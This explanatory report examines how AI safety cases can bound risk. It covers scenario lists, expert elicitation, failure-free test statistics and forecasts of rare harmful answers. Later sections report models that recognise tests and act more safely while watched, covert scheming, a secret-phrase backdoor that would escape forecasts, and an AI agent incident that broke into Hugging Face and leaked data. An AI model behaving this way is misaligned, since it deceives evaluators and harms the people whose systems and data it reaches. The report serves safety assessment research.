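### Why an incomplete list is a problem for a safety claim

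Suppose the scenarios on a developer's list have a combined probability of 0.4% a year, and the safety claim is that the total risk is at most 1% a year. The claim is true only if everything missing from the list adds no more than 0.6 percentage points. Adding a scenario cannot lower the total, so even if the estimates for the listed scenarios are accurate, they give only a lower bound on the risk, and a safety claim requires an upper bound.

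Jackson and colleagues report that this concern came up at the workshop, and that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. Analysts can still use such estimates to see which listed scenarios matter most, or which safeguard reduces them most. The estimates are less suitable for showing that a system is below a limit. Nobody has an objective test for when a list is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attack methods, and is harder still for loss of control over an AI system, which has no historical cases.

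How assessors summarise a list can make the problem worse. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, the headline result is the highest risk level among all the scenarios. This prevents an average from hiding a dangerous scenario, but it does not add the scenarios together. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is about one in 100, but the headline would still reflect one in 1,000. The method also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each risk level, which a reviewer should read alongside the headline.

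A developer can set aside part of the permitted risk as a buffer for scenarios that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend making this buffer ample, but the developer has to judge its size, and the list provides little evidence for that judgement. A developer can also use safeguards that work against many kinds of attack. For example, taking a model offline stops an attacker who has no copy from using it further, even if nobody foresaw the attack. This prevents most further damage if the attacker can do little more without the model.

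The cyber template uses this approach for novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that it places evidence directly under the claim about these attacks, without an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The later version with deadlines for detection, revision and shutdown supplies part of that argument and adds quantities that need values.

### Six ways to treat a quantity

An analyst can first check how much a quantity matters by varying it across its plausible range. Jackson and colleagues note that an error is less important when the result hardly changes. Errors do matter for the seven-day claim, because an extra day at any step makes it false.

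For a quantity that matters, the analyst has six options: measure it, extrapolate it, elicit it from experts, bound it pessimistically, set it by rule, or change the system or the claim so that the safety case no longer depends on it.

Measurement works when testers can observe the quantity under conditions close to those in the claim. For example, evaluators can give novices access to a model and record how much better they perform on a hacking exercise. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the estimates in a risk model before adding the results to it. The usual danger is that testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to be the norm. This failure becomes visible when another team or a real attacker gets better results from the same model.

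An analyst can **extrapolate** a value by extending a measured pattern to a later date, a harder task or a rarer event. This requires a reason to believe that whatever produced the pattern will continue. Extrapolation can fail at a threshold, where a small gain in ability makes a new kind of harm possible. Several new observations in a row on the same side of the forecast suggest that the pattern has changed.

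Analysts can ask experts to estimate a quantity when no direct data exist but the experts know something relevant. Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of expert judgement partly as a response to weak tests, and warn against relying on it too heavily. Workshop participants also thought that few people understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity well enough to give useful estimates. Experts who read the same papers may share the same mistake, so their agreement can be misleading. Analysts can later check how many outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, though for very rare events they may never be able to.

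**The analyst can use a pessimistic bound.** If the claim holds even with an unfavourable value, the analyst doesn't need to know the real one. The analyst must know which direction is unfavourable, which was not always obvious for repositories, and choose a value at least as unfavourable as the real one. Teams using the method of Wisakanto and colleagues compare their reasoning and keep the highest well-supported estimate. This guards against optimism, but the true value may still be higher than anyone on the team thought. A single observation beyond the bound proves it wrong. If every system fails, including those with good safeguards, the bound is probably much too pessimistic.

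**A regulator can fix a value by rule** and require every developer to use it, as EPA did for mining near WIPP. This ends disputes that evidence cannot settle and stops developers from choosing a favourable number. Other rules limit the result instead of fixing an input. For example, Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A fixed input can become outdated, and officials will notice only if they keep collecting data, as DOE does with boreholes. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI still lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

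**Developers can change the system or the claim.** Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its risk, and Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to follow the same order. A developer that removes a dangerous tool no longer has to estimate how often people would misuse it. The developer could also shorten the period the claim covers from a year to three months, which gives attackers less time to improve. A change can introduce a new problem. For instance, training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it more likely to flatter its users. Engineers who think they have eliminated a hazard may discover they were wrong when the same harm occurs by another route.

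The table applies the six treatments to four quantities in the cyber example. The entries are illustrations, and some show that a treatment fails.

| Treatment | Time to detect a novel attack | Executives' willingness to shut down | Attackers' future skill | Effect of later model enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Stage secret mock attacks and time the response | Not possible in advance; a drill tests the engineers | Test people with today's skills | Test the model with today's best tools and prompts |
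| Extrapolate | Use detection times for past attacks | Use past product withdrawals, though few are comparable | Extend the trend in recorded attacks | Extend the gains that earlier models made after release |
| Elicit | Ask investigators how much longer a well-hidden attack would take | Ask outsiders with experience of company crises | Ask security specialists for a range at a stated date | Ask people who build AI tools for a range over the period |
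| Bound | Use the longest undetected attack on record; the one-day claim probably fails | Assume that executives refuse; the shutdown claim fails | Give every attacker the skill of a state's hackers | Assume that the model reaches the top score on every exercise |
| Fix by rule | A regulator sets a standard delay | A regulator gives no credit for voluntary shutdown | A regulator defines a reference attacker | A regulator sets a standard safety margin |
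| Change the system or the claim | Start the seven days at detection and cover earlier damage in a separate claim | Give an outside body the power to shut the system down | Restrict access to vetted users | End the claim when the model or its tools change |

Mock attacks are the best starting point for estimating detection time, and experts can judge how much longer a real attacker might stay hidden. For later enhancements, it makes sense to combine measurement with a safety margin. Attackers' skill is harder to deal with, because vetting keeps out many attackers but does not limit the skill of one who gets in.

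The executives' decision remains the weakest part of the claim. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which companies record in advance what they will do in given situations. A company could lose a financial bond if it failed to act. This would change the executives' incentives, but someone would still have to estimate how they would respond. An automatic shutdown would remove their decision if they could not override it.

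Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that all five industries they examined also combine probabilities with fixed requirements: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They recommend the same approach for AI, but doubt that developers can yet give firm guarantees about models whose inner workings they do not understand. For now, a fixed requirement may be easier to meet in the equipment around the model, such as an automatic cut-off.

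### When experts cannot give a single distribution

Sometimes experts have no basis for saying which values of a quantity are more likely than others. They may know only that a probability is neither negligible nor close to 1. If an analyst represents this knowledge with a single distribution, the calculation will use a guess about the distribution's shape as if it were something the experts knew.

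An alternative is to give an interval for the probability itself. If experts put the chance that executives would order a shutdown between 50% and 95%, they do not have to say that 70% is more likely than 90%. The analyst carries both ends through the calculation. For the seven-day claim, the intervals might be:

- 0.30 to 0.90 for detecting the attack and revising the safety case in time;
- 0.50 to 0.95 for a prompt shutdown order, given timely detection and revision;
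- 0.98 to 1 for the engineers carrying out the order in time.

Multiplying the lower ends gives 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.147, and multiplying the upper ends gives 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855, so the probability of meeting the deadline is between about 15% and 86%. The steps need not be independent, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The range is wide, but it shows that the claim would be unreliable even if the most favourable estimates were correct.

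Wisakanto and colleagues use a simpler form of interval. Assessors place each probability, for a stated period, in one of nine bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond one in a trillion. The bands discourage false precision, but multiplying the probabilities of several steps widens the range. If three successive steps each have a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the combined probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. An assessor who then places the whole scenario in a single narrow band should explain that further judgement.

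Intervals do not help when experts have no basis for choosing the endpoints either. Experts can honestly give an interval from 0 to 1, but it cannot support any claim. A narrower interval that includes the permitted limit still does not show whether the quantity is within that limit.

A decision-maker may still be able to choose between options. Mengesha describes robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. They look for the conditions under which an option fails, and for options that give acceptable results in most futures. People who disagree about the probabilities can take part because the method does not require them to agree on one set.

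A small example uses invented losses in billions of dollars, including attack damage and the benefits lost by restricting the model:

| Option | Detection within a day | Detection after a month, prompt shutdown | Detection after a month, executives refuse to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Vetted users and automatic cut-off | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No release | 2 | 2 | 2 |

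One way to compare the options is by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. General release has no regret if detection is fast, but its regret reaches $20 billion − $0.8 billion = $19.2 billion if detection is slow and executives refuse. The greatest regret is $2 billion for no release and $0.5 billion for vetted release. Someone who wants to avoid a very costly mistake would choose vetted release.

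The table also shows that if slow detection would always lead to a prompt shutdown, general release has the lower expected loss only when the probability of fast detection is above about 81%. If executives would always refuse to shut the system down, that threshold rises to about 97%. The parties need to agree only on whether the probability exceeds these thresholds, not on its exact value. They should also consider who bears each loss, since the developer would lose sales while other people might suffer most of the damage from an attack.

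Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several risk models. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first. This agreement helps in choosing a safeguard, but the best available option may still be too dangerous. In the example, vetted release keeps losses below $1 billion in all three futures. A fourth future that nobody listed, such as the theft of the model, could raise losses well above $1 billion.

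## How far failure-free tests can support a claim about future use

A developer can estimate how often a system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. For the failures that matter most to a safety case, the count is usually zero, so the analyst has to work out how high the failure rate could be without making that result surprising.

A test record with no failures supports a much weaker claim about future use than it may seem to, even if future uses resemble the tests in every way that affects failure. That assumption favours the developer, since real users and attackers may do things that no tester tried.

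### The 3/n limit

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one use. Suppose that p stays the same and that the outcome of one test does not affect another. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

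p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is three in 10,000. If people then use the system 10 million times, a failure rate at that limit would produce 3,000 failures on average. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10 million uses, the developer needs about 30 million tests without a failure.

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a developer's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the US average of about one death per 100 million miles. One death in n miles would raise the 95% upper limit on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

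A limit of this kind means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that people use the word "confidence" for both, although the two meanings are radically different. A reviewer who wants the probability that the claim is true also needs a prior belief about the failure rate.

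The formula also treats 10,000 near-identical prompts as 10,000 separate tests. Suppose a tester picks one kind of request at random and sends 10,000 versions of it. A system that fails at random once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of a failure-free run. A worse system, which always fails on one in every 1,000 kinds of request, has a 99.9% chance, so a failure-free run is evidence that the system is the worse one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who makes the most cautious assumptions about such dependence can eventually lose confidence as failure-free runs accumulate. Failures that cluster by topic, wording or date suggest that the tests were not independent. A new batch of tests with a failure rate well above the limit suggests that p has changed or that the first batch was unrepresentative.

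### Even odds after a long clean record

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for p, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the prior, the probability that p exceeds b after n clean tests is (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as before, but now there is a 95% probability that p is below the limit, given that prior.

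The same prior gives the probability that the next m uses will all succeed:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 failure-free tests, the probability of no failure is almost exactly 50% over the next 10,000 uses and about 0.1% over the next 10 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if a continuously running program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other evidence, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote the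 1993 paper because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours.

Observers are unlikely to start with a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely. Such a prior gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time, and few developers would bother to test a system that bad. Littlewood and Strigini agree that their version of this prior is unrealistic, so they also tried optimistic priors. In one example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million. With one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failing, so the test added only four percentage points.

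Strong prior beliefs could come from a developer's record with earlier products. If a company has succeeded n times out of n, and the analyst again starts from ignorance, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the ninth product still has a 10% chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. An earlier product counts as a success only if it met the same strict requirement, which takes a very long record to establish.

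Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

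Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten it enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Extending this trend, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults people trigger most often tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If a developer retrains a model to refuse a prompt it used to answer, the earlier failure-free tests were strictly tests of a different system.

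Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Thirty million short prompts may be affordable. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was harmful, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output can take much longer than producing it. Thirty million tests of an agent that works for hours on each task would be far more expensive.

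### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assuming ignorance about the failure rate is too pessimistic for most systems, but few assessors can justify a full probability distribution for it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, requires only a partial one. An assessor might state only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The analyst then considers every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

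*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) introduced a version in which the assessor states only the probability that the system has no relevant fault. Suppose the assessor puts this at 90%, and the system completes 10,000 uses without failure. The analyst wants the lowest probability that the next 50,000 uses will also be without failure, given the assessor's estimate and the test record.

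The other 10% could be spread over any failure rates above zero. The least favourable choice puts all of it on a single rate, q. Let x be the probability that a system with this rate passes the first 10,000 uses, so x = (1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. It passes all 60,000 with probability x⁶. Bayes' rule then gives

P(next 50,000 uses are clean) = (0.9 + 0.1x⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

The probability of 50,000 more clean uses is lowest, at 94%, when x ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to about one failure in 27,000 uses. A fault like that has a 69% chance of causing no failure in the first 10,000 uses and an 84% chance of causing at least one in the next 50,000. The probability is higher when x is close to 1, because the fault is so rare that it will probably cause no failure in the next 50,000 uses either, and when x is close to 0, because the fault is so common that the clean record has almost ruled it out. An analyst who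 started with no knowledge of the failure rate would give only a 17% chance of 50,000 clean uses.

The answer depends on the ratio of future to past use, so the same 94% applies to 5 million uses after 1 million clean ones. Bishop and colleagues calculated how strong the prior belief must be to reach a given level of confidence:

| Future uses, as a multiple of past clean uses | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
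|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Failure-free operation can add a lot of confidence about a short future period. An assessor who gives a 50% chance that the system is free of faults can, after a failure-free test, be 95% confident that a period one-fifth as long will also be failure-free. To be that confident about a period 100 times as long as the test, the assessor must have been about that confident before the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the least favourable prior also changes with the question. In the example, the worst failure rate for the next 10,000 uses is about one in 14,000 instead of one in 27,000, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each period.

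The method protects against unjustified details in the prior, but not against an inflated starting belief. Bishop and colleagues say that this belief usually comes from good development practice and extensive checking, and they treat how much confidence these deserve as a separate problem. As reasons for caution, they cite the first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Even an assessor who is 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than required would still need 69 million miles of testing, down from 275 million.

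Few people would claim that a language model has exactly zero probability of producing a harmful answer. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such a belief about complex machine learning systems in general, but find it plausible for very simple safety monitors in controlled settings. A zero-failure claim may therefore be easier to support for a simple cut-off outside the model than for the model itself. An assessor can also replace "no fault" with "a failure rate below some very small value". If the assessor in the example is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million, the answer for the next 50,000 uses falls by only about half a percentage point. The difference would be large over 10 million uses, because the least favourable case under this weaker claim is a system that fails at exactly that rate, however long it has run without failure.

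*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the chance of an accident on the next use. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. At first, most of the calculated risk comes from the 20% chance that this is wrong. After 1,000 failure-free uses, the most pessimistic estimate of the risk is about one in 10,000, still ten times the claimed rate. Claiming an even lower failure rate with the same 80% confidence would hardly reduce the estimate at this stage, so the developer would do better to find evidence that raises the 80% confidence.

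### Turning clean use into a limited next period

Developers often start with a small pilot and expand if nothing goes wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a limit on each expansion, which Bishop and colleagues call the confidence horizon. It is the amount of future operation for which the probability of no accident stays above a chosen target. With a 92% prior belief and a 95% target, the horizon is five times the past accident-free operation.

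The horizon is an amount of use, so it arrives sooner in calendar time if use increases. A fixed fleet of vehicles that has run for two months without an accident reaches the horizon after another ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet reaches it after √(5 + 1) − 1 times the elapsed time, or about 1.45 times. An AI service can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. If a pilot produces 10,000 clean uses in a month and the developer admits customers who make 50,000 uses a day, the service reaches the horizon in one day. The claim also requires the new customers to use the system in the same way as the pilot group.

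If the assessor believed the system had no fault, a single failure caused by the system disproves that belief and removes all confidence in future operation. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one accident would be alarming. It is less useful for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe vehicle will eventually have an accident.

After a system is updated, evidence from its past use also no longer applies directly to its future use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that lets an assessor count safe operation from before a change if there are grounds to assume the change was an improvement. For a retrained language model, the assessor would need separate evidence to support that assumption.

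### Forecasting failures that no test produced

A count of passes and failures does not show how close a model came to answering the dangerous requests it refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures across more queries than were tested. They note that evaluators typically test hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

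Because a model's answers vary by chance, each query has some probability of producing a harmful one, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. A query that works once in 10,000 attempts will almost always pass a single test. They make a forecast in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, for each test query. Evaluators can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, or sample many answers and count.
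2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and find the fraction of queries, S, that score at least as high as each one.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries along that line multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A model that seemed safe in a test of 1,000 queries would be fairly easy to misuse for anyone who found the worst of 100,000 and tried it repeatedly.

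The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line at high scores. They support this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but do not prove that it must apply.

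To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The longest forecasts therefore covered 900 times as many queries as were used to fit the line.

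The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. For the worst query in 10,000, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

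The direction of the error also matters for a safety case, because a developer who relies on a single forecast will underestimate the danger if that forecast is too low. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Those results concern the probability of one exact harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts' average error was only a factor of about 1.5. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. But the experiment covered only 10,000 queries, and it dealt with more common behaviour, since a query had to produce the keyword at least once in 100 or 500 answers to receive a usable score.

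Small probabilities can also add up across many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

These forecasts give a single value without a range of uncertainty, so they do not provide the upper limit that a safety claim needs. Jones and colleagues list adding a range as future work. A forecast above the permitted level is a good reason to delay release, but a forecast below it is much weaker evidence of safety. The 3/n formula does give an upper limit, though it is often too high to be useful.

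Before relying on the method, a developer can test it on its own model by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and checking its forecast against the results for 100,000. If the highest scores curve away from the line, or if a different set of test queries gives a very different forecast, the sample has probably not reached the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. After release, monitors can compare the highest elicitation probability they see with the forecast for that number of queries.

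The method also assumes that dangerous queries come from the same distribution as the less dangerous ones in the test. A model that misbehaves only when a query contains a secret phrase would break this assumption. If no test query contained the phrase, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries and could still fall along a straight line.

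## How evidence about AI differs from evidence about a repository

The 3/n limit and the forecasts of rare failures both assume that future use will resemble the tests. Repository engineers make a similar assumption when they extrapolate a few years of measurements over thousands of years, but they have reasons from physics to think it holds. AI developers have no accepted theory of how a model will behave in new conditions. However, they can repeat many tests cheaply, check some of their forecasts within months and sometimes withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous.

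| | Repository | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for extending results | Established laws of physics and chemistry | No accepted theory of model behaviour |
| Precedents | Natural deposits and groundwater up to millions of years old | A few years of earlier models and recorded incidents |
| Pace of change | Very slow in the host rock | New models every few months |
| Reaction to tests and safeguards | None from the rock | Attackers adapt, and models may behave differently in tests |
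| Repeating a test | Often slow | Often cheap |
| Checking a forecast | Impossible for the distant future | Often possible within months |
| Correcting a mistake | Difficult once the site is sealed | Possible for a hosted system, but not for released copies |

### What physics does for a repository

Swift describes repository models as resting on "well-accepted natural laws" and measurements of the site. Some designs, for example, put the waste in copper canisters. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Handling of Timescales in Assessing Post-closure Safety* (2004) gives two arguments for trusting the canisters: thermodynamics shows that copper is stable in deep groundwater, and mass balance shows that it corrodes slowly. The mass-balance argument is that corrosion cannot use up more copper than the substances in the surrounding water can react with. Engineers can therefore use the amount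 of those substances to set an upper limit on corrosion, without observing a canister for 10,000 years.

Nobody knows of a comparable limit for a language model. A developer can inspect every number inside the model and still have no law for predicting how often it will refuse a new kind of request. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify how a system might fail and put bounds on those failures. A frontier AI system works on open-ended tasks, and its errors can look like correct answers.

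However, physics covers only part of a repository assessment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers the host rock at a well-chosen site reasonably predictable for 100,000 to a million years, but people's habits are highly uncertain even over a few years. Analysts therefore assume that people's nutritional needs will stay the same, and the agency warns against reading the calculated doses as predictions of harm to real people. Swift adds that assessments generally leave out deliberate sabotage. An AI safety case about misuse cannot leave out deliberate attacks, because its main subject is what users and attackers will do. Most of its difficult questions are about human behavior, which repository engineers handle by assumption.

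Repository engineers also have evidence from the distant past. Researchers measured isotopes in the water held in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation, and compared them with a model in which substances moved through the rock only by diffusion for up to two million years. The comparison supports the view that diffusion would also control the movement of any radioactive material that escaped into this rock. The AI record covers only a few years and mostly concerns models that developers have since replaced.

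The rock around a repository does not respond to the barriers engineers build. With AI, attackers study a filter and change their requests to get past it, and a model may behave differently because it is being tested.

### Repeating tests, scoring forecasts and withdrawing systems

After an accident, investigators can often run the same AI system again, whereas geologists cannot rerun a volcanic eruption with one condition changed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wants independent investigators to be able to reproduce harmful behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

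Forecasts about AI can also be checked soon enough for people to learn from the errors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, with four successes in the AI group instead of the predicted 21 or so. Volcanologists' estimates for Yucca Mountain can't be checked this quickly. But quick checks work for common outcomes, and a forecaster who predicts these well may still be poor at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

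A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and switch it off. For example, OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and restricted researchers' access to it.

Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that define the model), anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can no longer recall the model or install a correction. Theft of the weights has the same effect. A safety case therefore has to justify the decision to release the weights beforehand, because later monitoring can show that the decision was wrong but cannot reverse it.

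Withdrawing a model also cannot undo harm it has already done. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Switching off the model would not retrieve any copy that someone had already downloaded. Monitoring and withdrawal work best against harm that builds up over days or weeks, and offer much less protection against a single event that kills many people.

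### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell a test from real use, its test results may describe only its behaviour in tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell the difference. They collected 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record shown to a model, they asked up to five questions about where the record came from and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test.

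The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition 1. Results for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model in the study had a higher result than its other models.

These figures are approximate. The records of real use came from public collections and may not resemble the traffic any one company receives. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use, so part of the score reflects writing style. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

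Internal evidence suggests that models sometimes recognize tests without being prompted to. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 stated in about 9% of records that it might be in an evaluation. If internal signs are more common than such statements, an evaluator who reads only what the model writes will miss many cases.

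A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety case only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models to reduce covert behaviour (hiding what they are doing). Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and that part might not carry over to real use.

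*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a contrary result from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect of recognising a test probably differs between models and kinds of behaviour, so a developer cannot assume that someone else's experimental result applies to its own model. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

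Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference as

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in real use.

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, meaning that the test rate is 20 points below the real rate, then the real rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test seemed to support it.

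If an evaluator averages results across test-like and realistic settings, more runs will not reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. If the evaluator mixes the settings equally and reports only the average, both models will score 50%, however many runs there are. To tell the models apart, the evaluator has to report results for each setting separately.

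If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, the evaluator knows that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. Test results are much weaker support for a claim that a model rarely does something harmful, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Tests therefore usually provide better evidence of danger than of safety. The main exception is a test that makes harmful behaviour more likely than it would be in real use, because the rate in the test can then serve as an upper limit on the rate in use.

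### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model may have an ability and still not help the people a safety case is about. AI models have outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised concern that they could teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

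Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

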